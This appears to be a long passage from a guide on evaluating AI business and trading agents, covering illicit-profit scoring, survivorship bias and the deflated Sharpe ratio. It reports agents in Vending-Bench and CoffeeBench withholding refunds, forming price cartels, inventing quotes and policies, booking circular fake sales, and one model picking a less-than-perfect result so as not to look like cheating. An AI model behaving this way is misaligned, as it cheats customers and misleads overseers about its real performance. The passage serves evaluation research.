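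Summary statistics are a poor substitute for checking positions. *Form PF and Hedge Funds* (2016) simulated option-selling funds built to look identical on a US regulator's risk form. An agent that knows the test scenarios in advance could also move its risk to an event that none of them covers, so some scenarios should stay secret.

The evaluator can also subtract the cost of insuring the agent against these losses. For the fair bet that earns 11.1% in nine years out of ten, insurance against the loss in the tenth year costs $11.10 for every $100 the agent starts with, which exactly cancels the apparent profit.

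Repeated simulations can also help, because each run can have different events. A disaster with a 10% chance per run has an 88% chance of appearing at least once in 20 independent runs. If the chance is 1% per run, it takes about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the disaster, by the earlier 3/n rule.

A run that loses everything should count as −100% in the average, and the evaluator should also report the median and the share of ruined runs. A logarithmic score needs an extra rule for ruined runs because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Without one, a single ruined run each would give GLM-5, Gemini and Kimi the same average score of minus infinity, even though their losses differ greatly.

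To compare agents fairly, the evaluator can also equalise their risk by giving them the same starting money, credit and limit on losses in the stress scenarios. Adjusting returns to the same volatility afterwards is easier, but it doesn't account for possible disasters that didn't occur during the test.

Finally, the agent's instructions should match how it is scored. If its only goal is to reach $1 million, finishing with $900,000 is no better than finishing with nothing, so a sensible agent that is short of the goal near the deadline will gamble. An evaluator who wants to measure careful money management should tell the agent that every dollar adds to its score and that losing everything carries a heavy penalty.

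## Excluding profit from cheating, rule-breaking and outside help

An evaluator uses profit to learn about the agent, so money that came from cheated customers or a helpful employee may not support the claim under test. This makes an evaluator's profit score possible to game, though a trader's may not be if the trader keeps the money. Agents can cheat, developers can tune a model to the test, and outsiders can add money or do part of the work. Similar problems occur in tests that don't involve money. In August 2026, METR found that agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had tried to learn how it was scored.

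### Unpaid refunds and price cartels

Much of the evidence of cheating comes from Vending-Bench, especially its Arena version, where several agents run competing vending machines at one location and can email each other. Anthropic described some of this behavior in the system card, or testing report, for Claude Opus 4.6. In one run, the model considered paying a customer a $3.50 refund, then reasoned that it could skip it because "every dollar matters". It also asked a rival to charge $2.50 for snacks and soft drinks and $3.00 for water, as another competitor had agreed to do. According to the business magazine Inc., the model told a supplier about cheaper quotes that Andon Labs says it had made up.

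Withholding refunds saved the model hundreds of dollars. Futurism reports an average final balance of just over $8,000, so most of the model's roughly $7,500 profit came from other sources.

Later Claude models differed in how often they cheated. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but less often than earlier models, and found no other deception. The next model, Claude Fable 5, formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). If both models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 10% of the time. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reported that the later Claude Opus 5 paid out just $8.54 in refunds over six Arena runs and broke 11 truces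 with rivals.

The problem affects models from more than one developer. Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School worked with Andon Labs to test 20 models from several companies, according to Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026). They neither told the agents to break rules nor forbade it. Agents invented company policies to avoid refunds, and three of them formed a cartel they named the Bay Street Triumvirate. The cartel broke up when one member discovered another was undercutting the agreed prices.

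Cheating doesn't reliably lead to higher profits. Fable 5 earned less than Claude Opus 4.7 in the single-player test, and in the Arena it finished behind GPT-5.5, which never accepted an offer to collude. Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 and earned less, though probably not mainly because it was more honest. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers, paid honest ones about twice as much, and often left its machine mostly empty.

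The test's design may encourage some of the misconduct. The Vending-Bench 2 instructions tell the agent that only its bank balance counts and that it should "do what it takes" to maximize profits. Anthropic isn't certain how much this wording matters. Every action also uses simulated time, and the time spent answering a complaint can cost the agent more than a $3.50 refund. In the Harvard study, agents paid for the text they generated, and some stopped considering refund requests at all. Real shops also save time by ignoring complaints, but their customers can dispute the card payment or complain to a regulator. A simulator without such consequences makes cheating look more profitable than it is.

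Agents may also behave differently in a simulation because they suspect that the people in it aren't real. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. Opus 4.8 considered whether anyone would report it for collusion, then raised its main drinks prices by about 34% anyway. An agent running a real business might therefore misbehave less than it does in the simulation, or more if it thought nobody was watching.

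### Fake sales in CoffeeBench

In a market with several firms, agents can report profits without earning any money. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulates a coffee trade in which six agents run two farms, two roasters and two retailers. In the main test, each agent tried to maximize its own net income over 90 days. The researchers observed no misconduct, and no tested roaster messaged its rival.

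They then gave both roasters a target of either $20,000 in revenue or $8,000 in net income over 30 days, and threatened to replace any that missed it. Both targets were higher than any model had achieved in that time without one. GPT-6 Astra ran one roaster, and one of four models ran the other. The table shows how many runs included a *circular trade* at an inflated price, in which the two roasters sold goods to each other for far more than consumers would pay.

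| Model running the rival roaster | Revenue target | Income target, stock kept at cost | Income target, stock revalued |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

In one run with a revenue target, two Astra agents sold each other 30 kg of roasted coffee at $1,000 per kg, about 60 times the market price. Each recorded $30,000 in revenue. When Astra proposed a similar deal to Claude Sonnet 5.5, Sonnet refused because the trade had no economic substance.

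The same trick can inflate net income if the accounts value unsold stock at its purchase price. In another run, one roaster sold the other a kilogram of green coffee for $12,000. The coffee had cost it $7, so it recorded a profit of $11,993. It bought a similar kilogram back for $12,000 and kept it on its books as stock worth that amount. Neither firm had to pay within the 30 days. If the accounts value the stock at a market price of about $7 on the last day, each firm records a loss that cancels the profit.

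This revaluation made the trades rare, but two Astra agents found another way to profit. Near the end of the run, they stopped selling their better coffee to retailers and sold it to each other at the highest price the revaluation allowed.

These rates describe pairs of models, always with Astra on one side, so they don't show what two Gemini agents would do. Each also comes from only three runs. Even if Sonnet's rate was the same in all three conditions, finding none in nine runs only puts an upper 95% bound of 28% on that rate.

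With two Astra agents and a revenue target, adding one sentence that either warned of an external audit or banned fake sales reduced the number of runs with inflated trades from three out of three to none out of three. Average revenue fell from $34,514 to about $17,300, which was below the target, and the agents sold real goods at a loss to reach even that amount. Without the added sentence, the test would have overstated how much Astra could really sell by a factor of about two.

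### Raising the price of one's own holdings

A trader can do something similar in a *thin market*, where few people trade and a small order can move the price. Suppose an agent holds 10,000 prediction-market contracts priced at 20 cents each, then buys another 100 at 35 cents, which costs $35. If the evaluator values the holdings at the latest price, the original contracts appear to have gained $1,500. The agent could not sell them all at 35 cents, so it could not turn that full gain into cash.

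The evaluator can avoid this by waiting until the contracts pay out. If the test has to end earlier, the evaluator can value the holdings at what other traders are offering for the whole amount. If those traders would buy 1,000 contracts at 19 cents and 9,000 at 15 cents, the original 10,000 are worth $1,540, rather than $3,500 at the latest price.

### What developers can tune

*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research which found that developers have distorted AI rankings by publishing results selectively, training models on test material and adjusting the format of prompts.

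A simulated business is especially easy to train for. A developer can let a model practice in the same simulator thousands of times until it has learned which suppliers are honest and how much customers will pay. The model then earns more in that simulator, but what it learned about those suppliers and customers doesn't apply to a real shop. This problem differs from leaked future data because the model learns the simulator's rules rather than what happened on particular dates.

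Even the choice of settings can change the result. In CoffeeBench, Gemini 3.8 Flash lost $210 on average at its highest reasoning setting and made $4,164 at its lowest. Each setting had only three runs, so much of that difference could be luck, but a developer could still publish only the better figure. The choice of platform can matter as much. In Prediction Arena, for example, a developer could report only the small losses on Polymarket and leave out the much larger ones on Kalshi.

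To limit this, the evaluator should fix the platform, settings and prompt before the test, or let each developer choose them using a separate practice version. In the second case, every model should also run once under common settings, so that readers can see how much the tuning added.

### Curious customers and human helpers

When an AI agent runs a real business, some customers buy because the seller is an AI. These sales are real, but they may fall once the novelty wears off or AI shops become common. The evaluator can ask buyers how they heard about the shop and report sales from news coverage separately. A better test is to open similar shops under ordinary names, some run by people and some by agents. The evaluator should still obey any law that requires an AI seller to identify itself.

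Publicity can also reduce profits. Andon Labs reported in 2025 that people at the AI companies hosting its vending machines often tried to trick the agents several times a day. One customer persuaded an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 to sell $50,000 in store credit for $1,000, then paid the $1,000 with that credit. The agent later described this as a "major cash injection". An ordinary shop would have fewer such customers, so these losses are better evidence of how easily the agent can be fooled than of what it would normally earn.

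Human help is easy to overlook. According to Andon Labs' 2025 report on its seven machines, the company's staff ordered and restocked goods for a fee, handled refunds, checked at least some emails and reminded agents that they were supposed to make a profit. Even with this regular help, none of the agents made a meaningful profit. Yet in June 2026, Fortune described the machine in Anthropic's office as an experiment in letting an agent run a business with no human input. The later machines may have needed less help, but without a record of that help, nobody can tell how much of any improvement is due to the agent.

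Some supervision is unavoidable in a real business. Soltes suggests that the simplest legal answer may be to hold the managers overseeing an agent responsible for its actions, but notes that constant supervision removes much of the benefit of automation. The evaluator should therefore subtract the cost of supervision from the agent's profit. If a shop earns $4,000 a year but needs three hours of help a week at $25 an hour, the help costs $3,900 a year and leaves $100.

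### When profitable fraud counts as ability

Whether illicit profit should count depends on what the evaluator is trying to show. If the nominal question is whether an agent could do useful work for a company, money from fraud should not count, because fraud only moves money from victims to the agent and exposes the company to lawsuits. But an evaluator who claims that an agent cannot support itself outside human control can't ignore such income, because the agent could use it to pay for servers.

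Not every successful fraud in a test would bring in money elsewhere, though. CoffeeBench's circular trades raised reported profits, but no cash changed hands, so neither roaster could have used those profits to pay a bill. A bug that adds money to a simulated bank account is also worthless outside the simulator, although finding it may show skill at hacking. Deceiving a supplier is closer to an ability that could earn real money, but simulated suppliers may be easier to fool than people, so profit from fooling them is mainly a reason for further tests.

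An honest result, like a refusal, is weak evidence of safety because further training could make the agent dishonest. Sonnet's refusals in CoffeeBench show how it behaved under the instructions it was given, but not how much it could earn if it were willing to commit fraud.

### Three ways to score illicit profit

Suppose an agent earns $8,000, of which $600 comes from withheld refunds and $1,400 from a cartel with two rivals. The cartel's customers overpaid its three members by $4,000 in total. A second agent earns $6,500 honestly.

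| Scoring rule | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Count all profit | $8,000 | $6,500 |
| Void the run | No valid score | $6,500 |
| Deduct the harm | $3,400 | $6,500 |
| Report separately | $6,000 lawful, $2,000 unlawful | $6,500 lawful |

Voiding the run is simple and doesn't require anyone to put a price on the harm. It suits exploits that make the rest of the run meaningless, such as creating money through a bug. But it is severe if one unpaid refund cancels a year's work, and it removes evidence needed for a safety test. The rules must also specify how a void run affects the average, because dropping void runs rewards an agent that cheats whenever it is doing badly. If two of five runs are void and the other three average $6,000, the agent averages $6,000 if the void runs are dropped and $3,600 if they count as zero.

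Deducting the harm keeps every run in the average and penalises serious fraud more than minor offences. But the evaluator has to estimate the harm, which is difficult for a cartel because nobody knows exactly what prices would have been without it. The deduction must also allow for cheating that goes unnoticed. If a fraud gains g dollars and the evaluator detects it with probability d, cheating is profitable on average unless the penalty for each detected case is at least g/d. If reviewers find one withheld refund in four, a $3.50 refund needs a penalty of $14 to remove the incentive to cheat. Removing that incentive matters most when developers train agents on the score.

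Separate reporting gives readers the most information and lets one test support claims about both useful work and danger. But it takes more effort, and some cases are hard to classify. For example, inventing a competing quote is dishonest, though its legality may depend on the country and the contract.

Subtracting an agent's unlawful profit doesn't show what the agent would have earned honestly, because it might have used its time differently if it hadn't cheated. To measure what it can earn within the rules, the evaluator can run it again with an explicit ban on fraud, as Sugiura and colleagues did. The runs without the ban still show how readily it cheats.

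### Checks before accepting a profit

Reviewers should read the agent's messages and compare them with its actions. Its stated reasoning can help, but Andon Labs warns that a more capable model might hide its real motives. Records are harder to fake, and a simple program can use them to list every refund the agent promised but never paid and every price quote it cited but never received. Andon Labs also uses AI monitors that read short, overlapping stretches of text as the agent works. These can catch obvious problems but often lack the context to tell whether a statement is true, so another model periodically searches longer stretches of the history.

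Checking only for suspiciously high scores can miss cheating. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes evaluations where the model sometimes exploited the scoring and sometimes declined to. In one case, it chose a less extreme result because a perfect one might look like cheating.

The evaluator should calculate profit from bank or simulator records rather than from the agent's reports. It should count unpaid refunds, undelivered orders and store credit as debts, and exclude sales between related or cooperating firms from revenue. Prices for unsold stock should come from buyers the agent can't influence. Sugiura and colleagues exclude trades between firms that have sold to each other, use the median price over 14 days and set a ceiling. Their two Astra agents could still raise the price somewhat, so a fixed outside price list may be safer.

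Staff should log who helped the agent, when, for how long, and whether they did physical work, corrected a mistake or made a decision. Physical help may not matter to a claim about business judgment, but a person who stops the agent from selling a car for $1 has changed the result.

An evaluator can test whether a model has learned the simulator's quirks by changing the simulator without notice. The evaluator can rename the suppliers, change which ones are honest and alter what customers want, then give every model the same new version. Running a fixed set of business rules, which can't have memorised anything, on both versions shows whether the new one is harder. Suppose a model's average profit falls from $15,000 to $9,000, while the fixed rules' profit falls from $8,000 to $7,000. The extra $5,000 fall suggests that the model relied on features of the old version, provided there are enough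 runs to rule out luck.

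## Keeping failed and withdrawn agents in the record

Even when profits are honestly earned, results can mislead if they leave out the agents that lost money. *Survivorship bias* is the error of studying only the agents, funds or runs that lasted long enough to be counted. Swedroe's *How Survivorship Biases Happen* gives an example from the research firm Lipper. The 568 stock funds that existed in 1986 returned 13.4% that year. By 1996, the figure for 1986 had risen to 14.7%, because 24% of the funds had disappeared and the new calculation left them out. If every fund counts equally, the missing funds must have returned about 9% in 1986.

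### A hundred agents without skill

Suppose 100 agents trade for a year and none has any skill. Each quarter, an agent's lead over the reference portfolio is random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. At the end of each quarter, the operator switches off the 20% of remaining agents that did worst that quarter.

In a normal distribution, the top 80% of results average 0.35 standard deviations above the mean, and the bottom 20% average 1.4 below it. The agents that stay therefore gain an average of 1.75 points a quarter, while those that leave lose an average of 7 points in their last quarter.

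| Agents | Number | Average total lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off after quarter 1 | 20 | −7.0 |
| Switched off after quarter 2 | 16 | −5.25 |
| Switched off after quarter 3 | 13 | −3.5 |
| Switched off after quarter 4 | 10 | −1.75 |
| Still running | 41 | +7.0 |
| All | 100 | 0 |

A leaderboard that lists only the 41 remaining agents would show an average lead of 7 points, with a t-statistic of about 6. Subtracting 7 points from each survivor's result would correct this only because all the agents here are equally unskilled; when agents differ in skill, surviving is some evidence of it.

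The bias is much smaller in real mutual funds than in the example. Elton, Gruber and Blake (1996), in *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, followed every fund that existed at the end of 1976 and used merger terms to work out what investors in merged funds received. Linnainmaa (2010), in a draft of *Reverse Survivorship Bias*, puts their estimates at 0.71 to 0.91 percentage points a year. Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues (2002), in *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, studied 2,071 US stock funds and found that the bias grew with the length of the sample, from 0.07 points a year in one-year samples to about 1 point in samples longer than 15 years. They show that funds usually close after several bad years, so a short sample misses most of the losses that led to a closure. If a single period's return decides who drops out, as in the example, the yearly bias is the same for any sample length.

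Only 3.6% of those funds disappeared in an average year, compared with 59% of the agents in the example. The share of trading bots that disappear could be closer to 59% if operators switch off losing bots every few weeks. Agents can also disappear when a developer retires a model and a leaderboard lists only the models still on sale.

Resetting every account at the start of a season also hides earlier losses. An agent that loses 40% in one season and gains 30% in the next has lost 22% overall, but the new leaderboard shows only the gain.

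### How missing losers create false winning streaks

Economists often treat persistence, the tendency of past winners to keep winning, as evidence of skill. *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies* (Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues, 1992) showed that dropping the losers from the data can make persistence appear where there is none.

In a hypothetical test, an operator runs two kinds of unskilled agent, cautious ones with a quarterly volatility of 2 points and bold ones with 10, and switches off any agent that falls more than 5 points behind in a quarter. Cautious agents almost never fall that far, so the remaining ones have an average lead close to zero. About 31% of the bold agents are switched off each quarter, and the rest have an average lead of 5.1 points. Among agents that last two quarters, the leaders in the first are mostly bold, and they lead again in the second because the bold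 agents that fell far behind in either quarter have been removed.

A different removal rule can instead make results look less persistent. If the operator removes agents based on their total over two quarters, those that lost in both are the most likely to go, and many of those left had one good and one bad quarter. Carhart and colleagues found that looking only at survivors made persistence among real funds appear weaker. An evaluator therefore needs to know how agents left the test before treating a winning streak as evidence of skill.

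### Private trials and public winners

Fund companies sometimes start several small funds privately and open only some of them to the public, a practice called *incubation*. Evans (2010) found in *Mutual Fund Incubation* that incubated funds beat others by 3.5% after adjusting for risk, but that the advantage disappeared once the funds opened. In the Darden School of Business' *Watch Out for Fairy Tale Returns*, Evans describes a firm that incubated about a dozen funds and publicised one that had returned 30%. Investors put over $2 billion into it, but its public results were mediocre.

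Shirley and Stark (2016), in *Why Do Fund Families Release Underperforming Incubated Mutual Funds?*, found that many released funds had done worse than other funds during incubation. Companies tended to release these weaker funds when the funds had objectives that attract a lot of money.

A company could incubate AI agents far more cheaply than funds, by running a dozen trading bots for a few months and announcing only the best. Evans found that leaving out the early part of each fund's record removes the bias, while leaving out small funds does not. The same fix should work for agents, so an agent's record should start on the day outsiders could first follow it, even if the bot had already been trading real money for months.

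### The unlucky agents among the dead

Adding the failures back can instead make the average result too low. Suppose four unskilled agents each gain or lose 5 points a quarter, and the operator switches off any agent that loses in the first quarter. Two agents lose 5 points and stop. The third gains 5 points twice, and the fourth gains 5 and then loses 5. Their average quarterly results are −5, −5, 5 and 0, which average −1.25 points, although none of the agents is worse than the reference portfolio.

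Linnainmaa calls this *reverse survivorship bias*. If an agent has a true alpha of α and runs for T periods with noise ε in each, then

Expected average return = α + cov(1/T, Σε)

Agents that have bad luck early stop early, so a low sum of ε goes with a high 1/T, which makes the covariance negative. The records of agents that were merely lucky are not cut short in this way.

The average fund in Linnainmaa's data had a measured alpha of −0.71% a year, but a model of how investors abandon funds estimated the true average at 0.05%. The 0.76-point gap is about as large as the ordinary survivorship bias. The share of skilled managers is less certain. The 2010 draft estimated that almost no funds had a true four-factor alpha above 2% a year, while the published 2013 version estimated that about 12% did.

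An evaluator who wants the average skill of a whole field can add up every agent's quarterly leads and divide by the number of agent-quarters. In the example above, the six quarterly results average zero. If skill varies, this method gives more weight to the better agents because they last longer. For a single agent, the best solution is to let it continue with simulated money after its operator withdraws the real money.

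### Today's large companies in yesterday's market

Survivorship bias can also enter through the list of things an agent may buy. Equal holdings of Wang's 56 stocks returned 40.1% in 2020, against 17.2% for the S&P 500 fund, because the list consists of companies that are large today. A list drawn up at the start of 2020 would have included some companies that later shrank and missed some that later grew.

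An agent that picked from the list at random in 2020 would have beaten the fund by about 23 points on average, before costs. The advantage shrank to 6.2 points in 2022, and in 2026 the list trailed the fund by 0.7 points. We would expect this pattern if hindsight causes the advantage, but three periods can't prove that. Equal holdings also put more money into the smaller companies on the list than the fund does, which affects the differences.

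Comparing the agent with equal holdings of the same 56 stocks removes most of the unfair advantage. The dollar profit is still unrealistic, because nobody had that list in 2020. A backtest should use the companies that qualified on its first day and keep those that later went bankrupt or left the exchange, as FINSABER does.

### Prediction Arena's winners and losers

Prediction Arena shows both good and bad ways to report failures. Its agents traded every 15 to 45 minutes from January 12 to March 9, 2026. They could search the web, keep notes and put up to 15% of their account into any one market. On Kalshi, weather bets made up 71% to 97% of each model's settled positions, so the results there provide little evidence about other subjects.

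| Model | Kalshi, to February 14 | Kalshi, to March 9 | Polymarket, February 9 to March 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −7.2% | −16.0% | −0.1% |
| Grok 4.20 checkpoint | −4.4% | −20.0% | −1.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | −11.9% | −20.5% | −0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −7.2% | −25.9% | −2.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3% | −30.5% | −1.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −26.8% | −30.8% | 0.0% (no trades) |

All six models lost money on Kalshi, but Zhang and colleagues kept every one in the results until the end, so the main comparison has no survivorship bias. Average returns were −22.6% on Kalshi and −1.1% on the other exchange, but these figures overstate the gap. Judging by the account values, the Kalshi accounts lost only about 11% on average between February 15 and March 9.

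Before the main test, the Grok 4.20 checkpoint gained 10.9% in a 23-day run on Kalshi under the name "mystery-model-alpha". Zhang and colleagues call this the only profitable run on Kalshi with real money, and they rightly keep it out of the main results. Someone who left the same money with the model through both runs would have lost about 11%.

They also describe the earlier run's 55.2% success rate on settled bets as significantly above chance. But the run had only 112 trades, and even if each were an independent bet, 55.2% would be just 1.1 standard errors above 50%. The 50% baseline is also wrong, since a contract bought at 20 cents should pay out only about 20% of the time. The appendix doesn't list results for any other models from that earlier period, so readers can't tell whether this was one good run out of two or out of ten.

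The highest return in the abstract comes from a much shorter trial. On March 6, four newer models began trading with simulated money. Three days later, Gemini 3.1 Pro had gained 6.02% on Polymarket, which the abstract calls "the best return of any model across either cohort". The four models' results were:

| Model | Kalshi | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.00% (no trades) | +6.02% |
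| GPT-5.4 | +1.22% | −0.02% |
| GLM-5 | −4.09% | +0.30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.11% | −10.06% |

The average on Polymarket was −0.9%, and the largest move was Claude's loss, which the abstract omits. The simulated trades went through even when no real trader would have taken the other side. Zhang and colleagues say in the body of the paper that three days are too few for any statistical conclusion and that chance alone could explain differences of 5%. Yet in the abstract they present the result as showing that the platform's design has a profound effect on which models succeed.

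The comparison is also uneven because it covers three days for one model and four to eight weeks for others. On February 6, the Grok checkpoint's Kalshi account was up 15.5%. If its test had ended that day, the checkpoint would have had by far the best return.

### Registering agents and recording how they leave

Before the test starts, the evaluator should publish a list of every agent, with its exact model version, settings, starting sum, and start and end dates. The list should include private variants that the developer is running at the same time.

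The evaluator needs to publish a final result for every agent on its list, because registration alone does not show how the agents performed. Fund companies, for example, register incubated funds with the US securities regulator when they create them, but often close the unsuccessful ones without publicising their results (Gibson and Finke, 2014).

The rules also have to say what that result is when an agent stops early:

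| Event | What the final results show |
|---|---|
| The agent loses everything | −100% |
| The operator stops a losing agent | The account's value after selling everything, carried to the end date |
| The developer withdraws the model | The same value, marked as a shortened record; any successor starts a new record |
| The software crashes | The last value, plus the result of any rerun that the rules allow |
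| A new season starts | Both seasons, and the combined return |

To compare a closed account with a reference portfolio, the evaluator can assume that the remaining money moved into that portfolio on the closing day. Later market movements then barely change the agent's lead or shortfall. The table of 100 agents uses this method, so its total is zero.

The reason for a withdrawal matters when estimating skill. The Investment Adviser Association's *Rethinking Survivorship* (2021) notes that funds close because of poor skill, bad luck or reasons unrelated to performance. The association is a trade body for investment firms, which benefit from a kinder view of fund managers, but the distinction is sound. A model's retirement is not evidence about its trading if the developer announced the date before the test. But if an operator stops the model the day after a large loss, its record probably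 understates its skill.

Crashes need particular care because they may not be random. An agent might send more malformed orders when it is losing money. Suppose eight of ten runs finish with an average profit of $3,000, and the other two crash after losing $2,000 and $4,000. Dropping the crashed runs leaves the average at $3,000, while keeping them at their last values lowers it to $1,800. Wang avoids some of these gaps by recording each failed model call or unreadable reply and leaving the portfolio unchanged for that step.

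Sometimes the missing results cannot be recovered. Carhart and colleagues could not find an exact closing date for 250 of the 725 closed funds in their data, and 53 of those 250 had no returns at all. A reader can still calculate how bad the missing results would have to be to change the conclusion. If 20 agents registered and the 15 with published results averaged a 4% gain, the other five would need to have lost an average of 12% to cancel it. In Prediction Arena, every model in the main test lost more than 12% on Kalshi.

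## Counting every attempt behind the reported result

A developer can publish every result of the agent it entered and still leave out the versions it tried first. In KellyBench, a developer who reported only GPT-5.4's best run could have advertised a 34.1% gain from a model that lost money on average. Trying many prompts, models, settings or trading strategies and keeping whichever earned most can mislead in the same way. Each version the developer could have chosen to report is an *attempt*.

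### How good the luckiest attempt looks

If the attempts are independent and none has any skill, their t-statistics vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of them rises with the number of attempts:

| Attempts | Expected best t-statistic | Chance that at least one exceeds 1.96 | t-statistic that keeps the overall false-positive risk at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.5% | 1.64 |
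| 6 | 1.3 | 14% | 2.39 |
| 20 | 1.9 | 40% | 2.80 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 92% | 3.28 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | Almost 100% | 3.88 |

The last column assumes a one-sided test.

With one year of data, a strategy's t-statistic roughly equals its yearly Sharpe ratio, so the best of 100 worthless strategies will typically show a ratio of about 2.5. Even with five years of data, the best of 45 worthless strategies will typically show a ratio of about 1.

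Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, use an approximation for the expected best of N attempts:

m(N) ≈ 0.423 × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + 0.577 × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(2.718N))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. For 100 attempts, the formula gives 0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68 = 2.53. The blog post *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018) checked this by simulating 100 worthless strategies 10,000 times. The best result in each simulation averaged 2.50.

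### The Deflated Sharpe Ratio step by step

The Deflated Sharpe Ratio is the Probabilistic Sharpe Ratio with a higher threshold. Instead of asking whether the observed ratio is convincingly above zero, it asks whether the ratio is convincingly above what the luckiest of N unskilled attempts would show:

Threshold = d × m(N)

Here d is the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across all the attempts.

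The blog post gives the example of a strategy with a yearly Sharpe ratio of 2.5 over 1,250 trading days, whose returns have a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10. The strategy is the best of 100 attempts, and the yearly Sharpe ratios of those attempts have a standard deviation of 0.707.

1. Dividing by √252 turns the yearly figures into daily ones. The observed ratio becomes 0.1575 and the spread 0.0445.
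2. The threshold is 0.0445 × 2.53 = 0.1127 a day, or 1.79 a year.
3. The lead over the threshold, multiplied by √1,249, is 1.58.
4. The correction for skewness and kurtosis is √(1 + 3 × 0.1575 + 9 × 0.1575²/4) = 1.24.
5. Dividing gives 1.58/1.24 = 1.28, and Φ(1.28) is 0.90, which is below the usual pass mark of 0.95.

If the strategy had been the only attempt, the threshold would be zero, step 5 would give 4.5, and the score would be above 0.9999. The same record passes if it is the best of up to about 45 attempts and fails if there were more. The post describes its score of 0.90 as a 90% chance that the true Sharpe ratio is positive, which is the same misreading as with the Probabilistic Sharpe Ratio.

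Gencay applied the method to an AI agent's own search. GPT-4.1 proposed 100 strategies for trading large US stocks, and the system recorded every backtest. The best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 in 2017–2021, compared with 1.15 for holding the stocks in equal amounts. After 102 recorded attempts, the threshold was 1.21, and the strategy scored 0.86. In 2022–2025, which the agent had not seen during its search, the strategy's Sharpe ratio fell to 0.18. It earned 4.7% over those four years, while equal holdings earned 40.8%.

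The count should cover only the attempts behind the result being judged. In Gencay's data, an S&P 500 fund scored 0.98 as a single attempt but 0.31 when judged as the best of 102 attempts. Nobody found the fund by searching through strategies, so 0.98 is the fair score.

### Inputs that change the answer

The spread d can decide whether a strategy passes. In the blog post's example, luck alone would give 100 five-year records a spread of about 0.45 a year, well below 0.707. At that lower spread, the threshold falls from 1.79 to 1.14, the score rises to 0.99, and the strategy passes. The extra spread might mean that some attempts really are better than others, in which case the 1.79 threshold is too strict, or that the returns are noisier than the formula assumes. The evaluator should report the score for both spreads.

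Mixing up daily and yearly figures causes larger errors. The documentation for SharpeBench, a trading benchmark that also offers its formulas as a Python package, describes one such mistake. Up to version 0.19.0, the package assumed a spread of 0.5 per period instead of 0.5 per year. For daily returns, that is a yearly spread of about 7.9, so the best of 200 attempts would have needed a yearly Sharpe ratio above 22 to pass.

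The corrected default spread of 0.5 a year suits records of about four years but is too low for short tests. Over StockBench's 82 trading days, luck alone produces a spread of about 1.75 in yearly Sharpe ratios. The best of 100 unskilled agents would typically have a ratio of 4.4, which would score about 0.96 with the default spread and pass the test.

Luck raises the best result less when attempts are similar. If every pair of attempts has correlation ρ, the expected best is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.5, the expected best of 100 attempts is about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, the same as for 16 independent attempts. The measured spread between attempts shrinks by the same factor, so an evaluator who uses that spread has already accounted for the correlation and shouldn't also reduce N.

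When attempts fall into distinct families, analysts often combine each family into one portfolio, then count the families and measure the spread between them. An analyst can therefore choose a grouping that gives the result they want. The agent in Gencay's test used only 22 combinations of market indicators. Counting 22 attempts instead of 102, with the same spread, would lower the threshold to about 0.93 and raise the score to about 0.96. The strategy would then have passed, although it performed poorly in the period that immediately followed, 2022–2025.

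The number of attempts, N, is the hardest input to get right because some attempts go unrecorded. N should include abandoned drafts, colleagues' attempts on the same data, and backtests that an agent ran by itself before showing anyone a result. Software can help by recording each backtest automatically. The small open-source tool sharpe-gate makes users declare the planned number of attempts before the search and won't score a result that isn't in its records, but a developer can still run other attempts outside the tool.

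A reader who doesn't know N can divide 0.05 by a result's p-value to find how many attempts there could have been with the result still significant. Chen and Pu reported an alpha of 0.184% a day for their stock-picking agent, with a t-statistic of 2.46, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.014. That alpha would be significant as the best of three attempts but not of four. A result with a t-statistic of 4 would be significant as the best of about 790.

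### Other corrections

| Method | What it needs | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni or Holm | A p-value for each attempt | A few attempts |
| Deflated Sharpe Ratio | The best record, and the number and spread of attempts | The winner of a large search |
| White's or Hansen's test | Daily returns of every attempt | Many similar attempts |
| Probability of backtest overfitting | Daily returns of every attempt | Judging how the developer picks a winner |
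| Single-use holdout | Data that played no part in the search | An unknown number of attempts |

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% limit by the number of attempts. With five prompts, each needs a p-value of 0.01 or less. Holm's version is never stricter and often accepts more prompts. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, and stops at the first failure. If the p-values are 0.004, 0.012, 0.015, 0.030 and 0.200, Bonferroni accepts one prompt and Holm accepts three. Both remain valid when attempts are correlated, but they become too strict if the attempts are nearly identical.

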